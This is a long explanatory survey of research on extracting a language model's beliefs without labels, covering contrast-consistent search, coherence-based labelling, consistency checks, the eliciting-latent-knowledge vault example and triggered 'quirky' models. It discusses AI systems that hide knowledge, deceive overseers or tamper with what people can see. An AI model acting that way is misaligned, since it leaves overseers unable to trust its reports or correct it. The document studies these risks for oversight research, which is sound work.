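Burns and colleagues scored each probe twice, treating each of its two groups as the true one in turn, and kept the higher accuracy. This uses the test labels to choose which group is true, and it means that even a random probe cannot score below 50%. They also describe how statements joined by "and" could be used to make this choice without labels. Joining a true statement to a false one makes a false statement, so the combined statement should land in the false group.

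### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, common sense and reading comprehension. They compared it with zero-shot answers, where the model's answer is the option it assigns the higher probability, after shifting the threshold so that the answers split evenly between the two options. Across the models, excluding one that had been trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and the zero-shot answers averaged 67.2%. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%.

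Nearly two thirds of the four-point gain came from one model, T5, whose accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%. On RoBERTa, CCS was about two points less accurate than the zero-shot answers.

Burns and colleagues did not test models that were lying, but they came closest with UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions. They put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, hoping that the model would imitate them. Its zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the models behaved much the same when the opening questions had correct answers, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than imitation.

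The CCS paper also contains an early sign that consistency was not the main source of CCS's accuracy. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data varies most. When applied to the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair, PCA averaged 70.1% accuracy without using either loss, about one point less than CCS. Farquhar and colleagues later found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would. Writing the questions as contrast pairs probably accounts for most of the success of both methods.

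### Any yes-or-no feature can reach zero loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the two losses do not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its losses are

consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

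and its averaged answer is ½(h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h. The probe answers yes to every question that mentions an animal and no to every other question, and no probe can have a lower loss.

Their second theorem starts with a probe of any quality and an arbitrary list of answers. On each question where the probe's answer differs from the list, both of its scores p are replaced with 1 − p. This changes neither the consistency loss nor the symmetrical version of the confidence loss that Farquhar and colleagues use, so the altered probe gives every answer on the list with the same loss as the original.

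These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. The animal probe has to score high for "animal, Yes" and "no animal, No", and low for "animal, No" and "no animal, Yes". A linear probe cannot do this from separate signals for the animal and for the final word. If it adds *a* for an animal and *y* for "Yes", the scores of the two texts that should score high sum to *a* + *y* before the logistic function. The scores of the two that should score low have the same sum, so the first two cannot both be higher than the last two. The probe can succeed only if the model already represents the combination of the two signals along a separate direction.

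*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is how unrelated features mislead CCS, and cites evidence that models represent such combinations, even of arbitrary features. Truth has the same form, since a text is true when its final word matches the correct answer. That combination is clearly more useful to a model than the one involving animals, which could make truth easier to find. But the losses don't guarantee that CCS will find it, so the outcome depends on which combination is most prominent in the activations.

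### What the probes found instead

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the prompts. In one experiment, they appended "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, after the word "positive" or "negative" that completed the contrast pair. On Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, the label-free methods classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50% on the altered ones. PCA sorted the reviews by the added word rather than by sentiment, and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. Logistic regression with labels still worked, so the activations contained the sentiment of the reviews.

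Real data rarely contains stray words like "Banana", so the researchers also tested the effect of an opinion. Their prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, gave a review, and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. They then asked the model for its own view. On Chinchilla, CCS and the other label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. On T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

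Farquhar and colleagues point out that two explanations fit their result equally well. The probes may have found Alice's beliefs, or they may simply detect whether the word in Alice's opinion is the same as the word that ends the text. Detecting a repeated word would not involve a representation of anybody's beliefs.

Another experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion on the final example unstated. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and earlier examples in the prompt showed that Alice always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. PCA stayed accurate on all topics, but almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies while remaining accurate on other topics.

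This result is weaker evidence about beliefs than it first appears. Alice avoids the word "company" on purpose, so the probes tracked what she would say rather than what she thinks. Each text also ended with a sentence of the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'". Read literally, that sentence is true if Alice would give that answer, so a probe that tracked her answers could have been classifying the sentence correctly. Farquhar and colleagues also did not find the effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models.

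In the last of these experiments, which added no distraction, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla to judge answers from TruthfulQA with a plain prompt, with an instruction to read questions literally and avoid common myths, and with the same instruction addressed to a "Professor Smith". Either instruction raised accuracy, especially for PCA. They argue that a method that detected knowledge should not depend on such details of the prompt. However, Burns and colleagues had already noted that CCS needs a model that actively evaluates whether its input is true, and the instructions might change whether the model does so.

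### How many directions fit

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) examined how closely CCS narrows down the possible directions. Roger ran CCS for twenty rounds, requiring each new direction after the first to be at right angles to the previous one. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for example, ruling out the original direction reduced it from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that at least twenty directions could be the one that represents the model's beliefs.

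But directions at right angles can represent the same thing. Suppose three numbers in an activation each contain a noisy copy of the same signal, near 1 for true texts and near −1 for false ones. Three probes that each read one of these numbers would be at right angles and still give nearly identical answers. Roger's data fits this picture. Removing the single direction given by the difference in means reduced accuracy to about 50%, so the twenty directions did not hold twenty independent sources of information.

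Burns made a similar point in reply, asking how many of the directions were functionally equivalent. The experiment cannot settle this because Roger used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels scored at least 90%, and any two accurate probes must agree on most of those questions. They could still disagree on a claim like the one about learning styles.

In the post, random probes also averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets when given the better of their two possible signs, so 50% is the wrong baseline for CCS. Burns replied that an improvement from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors.

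Roger also found that on new questions the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe gets by giving every text a score of 0.4. The trained probes often scored both halves of a pair as true, or both as false, and still answered correctly because they gave the correct half a higher score. Their accuracy despite this inconsistency is hard to reconcile with the idea that consistency is what identifies truth.

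### Removing distractions group by group

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix that changes only the normalisation. Suppose that, along some direction, the "positive" activation is 3 higher than the "negative" one in every review with "Banana" and 3 lower in every review with "Shed". The average difference over the whole dataset is zero, so ordinary normalisation leaves this pattern in place. Normalising each group separately removes it by subtracting 3 from the differences in the "Banana" group and −3 from those in the "Shed" group. The signal for truth remains as long as each group contains both reviews whose correct answer is "positive" and reviews whose correct answer is "negative".

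Their method finds the groups without labels. It averages the two activations in each contrast pair, which should cancel whatever differs between the two halves, including whether they are true. It then runs a clustering algorithm on the averages and normalises within each cluster.

| Test on Mistral-7B | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
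| Alice's opinion added | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Prompt with Professor Smith | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The table gives accuracies. Cluster normalisation recovers much of the accuracy lost to the distractions, but it does not reduce the effect of the professor prompt, because that prompt adds no feature that divides the dataset into groups. Laurito and colleagues state that their method does not distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it attributes to someone it is simulating. The method's success also does not show what the probes had detected in Alice's case, because her opinion and a simple match between two words would both be constant within a group, and cluster normalisation would remove either.

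### Checking answers for contradictions

Consistency can also be used to test a model's answers without access to its activations. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses sets of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check cannot show which.

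"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests the logical consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the rating. Across 400,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% and by more than 0.5 in about 0.01%. In another case, Leela recommended a move, but its estimate of the player's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% once the move was played.

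Language models also failed checks of this kind. GPT-4 sometimes forecast a worse sports record for a later date, although records can only improve. GPT-3.5 sometimes became more likely to grant a defendant bail after Fluri and colleagues added crimes to the defendant's criminal record.

A contradiction proves that a model has made an error, but passing consistency checks shows little about whether its answers are true. A program that rated every chess position as a draw would pass all of the chess checks. A model that always repeated common opinion, or kept to one well-constructed lie, could also be perfectly consistent. Fluri and colleagues suggest that such checks might expose dishonest answers, assuming that honest answers are easier to keep consistent. That assumption may hold less well as models get better at keeping track of what they have said.

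Leela became more consistent as it got stronger, but slowly. Searching eight times as many positions reduced its failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Deliberately looking for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so a low failure rate on ordinary inputs can understate how many errors remain. Consistency checks will probably find fewer contradictions in stronger models without showing how many mutually consistent errors remain.

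### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen and colleagues went beyond contradictions in an algorithm called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It searches for a set of true and false labels that are not only consistent but also help the model to predict one another. The score of a set of labels is

score = α × (sum of the log-probability of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

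where α sets the weight of mutual prediction. They illustrate it with four claims, namely "lying is more harmless than honesty", "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code", and the reverse of each. Logic requires one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels.

Suppose we label honesty and correct code as the more harmless options. Both choices fit one idea of harmlessness, so the model might give each of the four labels a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to −0.42, and with α = 50, the initial value that Wen and colleagues used, the score is −21. If we choose honesty and hacking instead, the labels are just as logically consistent, but the model might give each a probability of only 0.3, for a score of −241. Mutual prediction therefore favors the first set of labels, while logical consistency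 alone can't distinguish between the two.

There are too many possible sets of labels to check them all, so the algorithm builds one up gradually. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally even if it doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels.

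| Task | ICM | Supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing an author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

The supplied labels are the benchmark's correct answers except in the third row, where they come from human annotators. The comparison with CCS is imperfect because ICM retrains the model, while CCS fits a small probe to an unchanged one. Even so, the labels ICM found gave results within about a point of those from correct labels on three tasks, including one on which people did little better than chance.

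The TruthfulQA figure matters most for truthfulness probes because labels that matched popular opinion would have scored badly on that benchmark. The most coherent labels for Llama 70B evidently matched established facts instead. However, a well-informed person would have given the same labels, so the result does not show whether the labels reflect the model's own beliefs or its representation of what such a person would say.

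Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM had to fail. They took pairs of poems, counted whichever one mentioned the sun as better, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's idea of a good poem. They conclude that ICM can recover only concepts that are already salient to the model. The same limit would apply to a model's own beliefs if some other way of sorting the statements were more coherent.

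Logical consistency played a small part in these results, and Wen and colleagues credit mutual prediction for most of the success. Removing logical consistency lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. On the task about helpful answers, though, the search without it almost always gave every example the same label.

The evidence on stronger models is mixed. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than correct labels with Llama 8B and about as well with Llama 70B. For training models to rate chatbot answers, ICM slightly outperformed 5,000 human labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse than the same number of human labels with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet.

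*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods can work. It treats coherence as a preference for simple answers, where the simplest set of answers is the one the pretrained model could describe most briefly. This preference prevents a model from fitting a few labels too closely. The paper argues that pretrained models provide the best practical measure of simplicity because they have learned from the largest available sample of text. People wrote most of that text, and if the model could describe their views on a subject more briefly than the facts, coherence would favour those views.

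### Stress tests from 2026

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual benchmarks make label-free methods look better than they are. In these benchmarks, nothing is more salient than truth, there are as many true examples as false ones, and the model can answer every question. Canavan and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time. They tested CCS, PCA and a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, in which a model labels examples and then uses its own labels as examples for the next round. The substitute's labels were about as accurate as ICM's in earlier work, but the results apply to ICM itself only indirectly.

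One test added distractions to solutions to maths problems. A note that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. A more natural test used political statements labelled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about correctness, nearly every method produced answers that matched political leaning better than correctness.

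Unbalanced training data had less predictable effects. CCS and PCA did as well as on balanced data, or better, when every solution in the training set was wrong, even though normalisation should have removed the information about truth. They did much worse when every solution was correct. On a dataset of safe and malicious computer commands, where at least 99% of the training examples were safe, almost no method had an AUROC above 0.75.

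The exception was a probe trained with labels on a much easier task, statements about which of two numbers is larger. Its training data included none of the commands, and it reached 0.87 with Llama 70B but only 0.67 with Llama 8B. Training on labeled questions that people can answer may therefore sometimes work better for harder questions than training on consistency, at least in the larger model.

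To test how methods handle questions without a factual answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with statements of political values. A good method should be confident about the maths and undecided about the values. Every method that used no labels from the target task was about as confident about the values as about the maths, including some that judged the maths well. Averaging many probes, or combining CCS with labels from an easier task, sometimes helped, but not reliably.

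Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had correct answers for their test sets. Someone using the same methods to check whether an AI system is breaking the law in ways people would not notice has no such answers, and might not discover that a method is inadequate until it fails badly.

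## The argument that richer models of people and the world make extraction harder

A probe that works on questions people can answer may still fail on questions they can't. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why such failures could become more likely as models become more capable. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. They reject a training method once they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples show what could go wrong but not how likely it is.

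### The diamond, the predictor and the reporter

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that controls a vault to protect a diamond. The system contains a predictor, a network that takes footage from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while the camera keeps showing a picture of it.

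To predict this footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads those activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthfulness probe is a very simple reporter.

People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, such as clumsy tampering by a weaker AI system, and must hope that it also answers honestly about tampering they cannot detect. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and reports that location in human terms. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from watching the predicted footage.

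| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | safe | safe | safe |
| A thief tampers clumsily and steals it | stolen | stolen | stolen |
| A thief tampers undetectably and steals it | stolen | safe | safe |

If the training examples include only safe diamonds and thefts that people can detect, the human simulator and the translator both match every label. But if the 1,000 examples include 10 undetectable thefts that people wrongly label "safe", the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside, because they consider a tie between the two reporters worrying enough even when every label is correct.

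Researchers have since built reporters that answer in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. One of these reporters uncovered a secret word from a model that had learned to hint at it without stating it. But a correct answer does not always come from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested a reporter trained on facts about invented people who were absent from the target model's training. When the input mentioned these people, the reporter gave facts from its own training. This error resembles simulating a human, because in both cases the answer comes from something other than the target model's knowledge.

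### Why greater capability could favour the simulator

A human simulator built on a weak model would often fail to match people's labels, because the model predicts their conclusions badly. A more capable model predicts those conclusions better, including the mistaken ones. In the vault example, the reporter has to contain a whole model of human reasoning to simulate a person, which takes a lot of computation. A language model trained on human writing already needs much of that model to predict text, so a reporter attached to it might only have to find where it represents what people would conclude.

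Translation could meanwhile become harder. A person might think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country", while the predictor might track what is at each point in space. The translator would then have to find the diamond among those points and check which of the person's categories its location fits. If the predictor represents only atoms, the translator must first work out which atoms make up a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the predictor and the person divide the world into different things.

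They worry more about messy internal computations that people would not recognise as concepts at all than about a mismatch as tidy as the one between diamonds and atoms, which they don't expect. They also think models might become harder to understand as they surpass people.

The two reporters therefore grow in size at different rates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that simulating a person takes 20 million parameters regardless of the predictor, while translation takes 1 million for the current predictor and doubles with each generation. After five generations, translation takes 32 million parameters, and a training method that favors smaller reporters will produce the simulator instead. This switch depends on the translator growing faster than the simulator.

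More capable systems can also find more plans that people cannot follow. The two reporters then disagree more often, and people become less able to supply labels that would distinguish the reporters.

### Two remedies and their counterexamples

One remedy in the report is to penalise complexity during training. A direct translator should be simpler than a human simulator, because it only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept, while the simulator has to specify all the concepts and how people reason with them. Training a separate reporter for a single question would make translation simpler still. The counterexample is a predictor so large and so unlike human thought that translating even one concept takes more parameters than simulating a person.

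A linear probe is a strict version of this remedy, since it is too simple to simulate a person from scratch. But if the model has already computed what a person would conclude and represents the result along a direction, the probe can read that direction. Restricting the probe then doesn't favor the truth over what a person would conclude, because both are equally simple to read.

As another remedy, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation, in addition to penalising the reporter's own computation. The predictor has to represent the theft before it can finish predicting the footage, whereas a human simulator needs the finished footage. The equivalent for a language model would be to prefer probes that read earlier layers.

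Their counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is complete, the predictor can infer that people will see nothing wrong before it has computed whether the theft will succeed. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it found evidence that the diamond was safe or that people would think so. It would finish earlier than an honest reporter and still give the right answers in training.

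The report also considers checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many situations. This might expose a reporter whose answers disclose tampering in one case but not in a nearly identical one where people cannot see it. A dishonest reporter could learn to pass those checks, but Christiano and colleagues think that some set of checks might make honesty easier than deception. None of their counterexamples proves the problem unsolvable, and Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

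Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers describe on the Transformer Circuits Thread, use a different training signal. One model describes an activation in words, and another reconstructs the activation from the description. This training does not directly reward copying people's mistakes. But a description only has to help the second model reconstruct the activation, so the training objective alone does not guarantee that people will understand the description correctly.

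### Counting the features that behave like truth

Burns, the lead author of the CCS paper, accepted in 2022 that a capable model would probably represent what people would say as well as what it believes, but expected few other features to behave like truth. On an ordinary question, a model might benefit from working out whether an answer is correct and whether people would accept it, but rarely from working out whether Bill Gates would accept it, unless the prompt mentioned him.

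If a search could find all the candidates, researchers would only need enough information to pick out the model's own belief. Choosing one of N equally likely candidates takes log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities:

3 candidates: log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits

1,000 candidates: log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10.0 bits

Burns expected one to three bits to remain and thought even ten would not be very different. The missing information could come from questions too hard for people. On these, the feature for what people would say should be close to 50%, while the model's own belief should be confident.

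But a model that is good at role-play may have hundreds of such features. It can write as an economist of any school, a conspiracy theorist or a fictional superintelligence with any ideology. Some of these characters could know as much as the model does and still disagree with it. The following hypothetical scores show how they complicate Burns's test.

| Statement | What people would conclude | The model's belief | What a fictional expert would say |
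|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| "This program has a flaw", where no reviewer can tell | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "The diamond is safe", behind a tampered camera | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The candidate features all give the same answer about Paris. Looking for the more confident feature can separate the model's belief from people's uncertainty, but not from the beliefs of a fictional expert who is just as confident as the model. It also doesn't help in the vault example or with the learning styles myth, where people are confident but wrong. Burns's test therefore works only where people know that they don't know the answer, which excludes cases in which someone has successfully fooled them.

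Burns also considered a feature for what an AI system with harmful goals would say. To lie deliberately, such a system has to keep track of when it is lying. Burns suggested that the cases where the system disagrees with the model's real belief should therefore be easier to predict from the activations behind the lies than from those behind the honest answers. This would be a useful clue if models simulate liars in that much detail.

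The reply about role-play weakens the arithmetic less than it seems to. Going from 3 candidates to 1,000 adds only about eight bits, which eight perfect yes-or-no tests could supply. But a real test that is right 70% of the time supplies only about 0.12 bits, so the roughly ten bits needed to single out one of 1,000 candidates would take at least 84 independent tests of this kind.

Finding the candidates is a more serious problem. A search that returns 20 of 1,000 features at random has only a 2% chance of including the model's own belief, and no later test can recover the belief if the search misses it. Burns hoped to find all the candidates by searching for logically consistent features, but the proofs by Farquhar and colleagues mean that consistency alone cannot keep the list short. Its length also depends on which features models actually represent.

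It is also hard to count these features from how well probes transfer between subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a probe may fail on a new subject even when a general truth direction exists, because training missed it. Good transfer also does not rule out additional directions that work only for particular subjects.

### Whether the model's belief is there to find

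All of this assumes that a capable model represents whether a sentence is true even when no person knows. Burns argued for this with the example of a prompt that contains several questions too hard for people, each followed by the correct answer. A model with the knowledge to answer them should detect that the answers are correct and predict that the next one will be too. Representing truth beyond human knowledge would then help it predict text. Burns estimated a chance of about 75 to 80% that future models will do this, perhaps with some changes to their prompts or training.

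Ravfogel and colleagues provide some evidence that knowing whether earlier statements are true helps predict later text. In a collection of news articles, 2.1% of the events that annotators were certain about had not happened. Pairs of these false events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. The researchers also found that Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending of a sentence about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones.

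However, in their toy model, a "true" statement is the one that appears most often in the training data, so a myth that most texts repeated would count as true. The same incentive could therefore lead a model to represent common opinion, and that incentive is weakest for facts that nobody has written down. Models may have other reasons to track such facts. In *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that systems often need to track the truth to achieve other goals, although they consider it an empirical question whether language models have beliefs.

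A model could also know something without connecting it to sentences. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level, never learned to relate its knowledge of the games to language. A probe that reads a model's response to a sentence would miss this kind of knowledge, even if the model used it to choose its actions.

### The case for cleaner concepts

Many researchers expect greater capability to make extraction easier. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* presents one version of this view, based on another researcher's understanding of conversations with Olah, a pioneer in the study of what neural networks compute internally. According to this account, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. More powerful models can represent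 those concepts properly, which makes them easier to understand. Olah found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than the older and less accurate AlexNet.

Olah expected this improvement to continue until models were roughly as capable as humans. Beyond that point, their concepts might stay clear but become alien to people. If so, each side could be right at a different level of capability, and steady improvement among weaker models would not rule out a later decline. The decline could also begin at different times in different subjects, since models can surpass people in one subject before another.

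Another reason for optimism is that models may come to represent the world in more similar ways as they become more capable. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis, reasoning that the models are all learning about the same world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested it after correcting for similarity that could arise by chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models' representations still matched more closely in which items were near neighbours, but the correction removed most of the apparent growth in the similarity of their overall layouts.

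Similar representations don't necessarily reflect the world, though. On one measure, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a similarity of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design. Two models could also have similar representations based on concepts that people don't have.

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) asked 20 people and five language models to rate 766 Mandarin words on ten aspects of meaning, such as space, time and emotion. They then related the ratings to brain recordings from a storyteller and 22 listeners. Larger models matched people more closely overall. The largest differences concerned animacy, emotion and social meaning. Because the study used the models' ratings rather than their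 activations, it provides only indirect evidence about what a probe could read.

Theory gives a more precise account of when translation is possible. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them using different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable has to account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. One agent's variable, Λ, is then guaranteed to be a function of the other's if and only if it meets two conditions:

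mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ

redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. You can determine it from either of two distant parts of the gas, and once you know it, measuring one part gives you no further information about the other. Any agent that predicts the gas correctly in this way must therefore represent the temperature in some form. Small departures from the conditions weaken this guarantee only slightly.

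The diamond's location can fail the redundancy condition. If X₁ and X₂ are recordings from two cameras that a thief has tampered with, neither recording determines where the diamond is. Translation may still be possible, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Even when the theorem applies, it does not limit how complicated the translation might be.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) derives a related condition for using a model of people's beliefs to learn from their judgements. People must sometimes notice each kind of problem that can occur, though they need not understand every situation. The condition would not be met if there were a form of tampering that nobody noticed.

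Extraction will become harder only if more capable models either represent people's conclusions as accessibly as their own beliefs or use concepts that are hard to express in human terms. Training must also favour the wrong reading when both the right and wrong readings fit the labels. Extraction will become easier only if models connect their knowledge to ordinary sentences and represent the result simply, and researchers can distinguish that result from other truth-like features. The vault example shows that the conditions for harder extraction could hold, while the evidence on convergence only partly supports the conditions for easier extraction.

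### A sentence that no truth probe can classify

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe can capture truth completely, however capable the model is. The argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Suppose a formal language that can describe arithmetic contains a predicate T that holds for exactly its own true sentences, so that T(S) ↔ S for every sentence S. As the proof in *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (2020) shows, the language must then also contain a sentence L that is equivalent to the denial of its own truth:

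L ↔ ¬T(L) ↔ ¬L

This is a contradiction, so no such predicate exists. Jansma constructs a similar sentence for probes: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is true if the probe returns FALSE and false if it returns TRUE, so the probe is wrong either way, whether or not it is linear.

Jansma tried this on Qwen3.5-4B with a small probe trained on 120 sentences. The probe classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly, but its scores for several versions of the paradox were scattered. Self-reference alone was not enough to make the probe fail, since it correctly classified "This sentence is written in English".

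Allowing intermediate scores solves only part of the problem. The sentence "This sentence is not true" can consistently receive a score of 0.5, the solution to x = 1 − x. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score, because any score below 0.5 makes it true and any other score makes it false.

The argument rules out a probe that is right about every sentence, including sentences about its own scores, but a probe could still be right about whether a diamond is in a vault. *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem* (2018) explains that Tarski avoided the paradox by defining truth for one language in a richer one. Researchers can similarly restrict a probe to statements that do not refer to its scores.

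A lie detector also has to measure belief, which avoids most of the difficulty. If the model believes Jansma's sentence, a perfect belief probe returns TRUE. That makes the sentence false, but the probe has still reported the belief correctly. The paradox returns only if the model can work out the probe's score and keeps changing its belief in response.

A truth probe on a small model fails on the same sentence, so the argument also does not imply that probes get worse as models improve. Jansma agrees that probes can still be useful and points out that the undefinability of truth has not seriously hindered mathematics.

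### Predictions that experiments can test

The two expectations differ on several things that researchers can measure as models become more capable.

| Measurement | If extraction becomes harder | If extraction becomes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Score on popular myths that the model knows to be false | Moves towards popular opinion | Moves towards the model's belief |
| Score when the model plays a character who disagrees with it | Follows the character more often | Follows the model's own belief more often |
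| Probes trained on labels with typical human mistakes | Reproduce more of the mistakes | Reproduce fewer of them |
| Questions the model can answer but the people labelling cannot | Accuracy falls further below accuracy on easy questions | The gap narrows |
| Number of separate truth-like features | Grows | Stays small |
| Complexity of the probe needed for a given accuracy | Increases | Stays the same or decreases |

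If probe accuracy rose at first and then fell as models overtook people in a subject, that would support the view attributed to Olah. To find this turning point, researchers would need to test models on both sides of it and know what the models believe about questions that people cannot answer.

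## Experiments on whose belief a probe reads

A probe can read someone else's belief instead of the model's own only if the model represents both. A puzzle from child psychology can help check whether it does. Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is out, somebody moves it to a green one. Anyone predicting where Maxi will look has to keep track of both his mistaken belief and the chocolate's real location.

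*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) gave stories of this kind to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and trained linear probes on activations inside their attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the probes could separately decode what the main character believed and where things really were. Shifting activations along the probes' directions changed the models' performance on such puzzles, so the models appear to use this information.

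The survey also reports evidence that models represent beliefs better and more reliably as they get larger and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. Representations of the real situation were fairly stable, but small, irrelevant changes to the prompt disturbed the representation of the character's belief.

This supports one premise of the argument that extraction will get harder, since larger models seem to represent other people's beliefs better. But it also means researchers can separate the two beliefs, at least when they have labels for both. "Reality" in these stories is whatever the story states, but to be useful for lie detection, a probe would have to separate a character's belief from something the model learned in training.

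### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In 2023, Mallen and Belrose created "quirky" models by fine-tuning language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. With "Alice" in the prompt, the models answered truthfully. A probe that finds the right answer in a Bob prompt has therefore found information that contradicts the model's output.

The probes trained only on Alice prompts, where the truth and the model's upcoming answer agree. Bob prompts pull the two apart. The researchers measured how much of the resulting drop in AUROC a probe could make up:

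share recovered = (probe with Bob − model's answers with Bob) / (model's answers with Alice − model's answers with Bob)

The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. In a hypothetical case where the answers had an AUROC of 0.95 with Alice and 0.35 with Bob, the probe would score about 0.88. Probes worked especially well in the middle layers, which fits Marks and Tegmark's earlier finding that late layers encode the answer the model is about to give.

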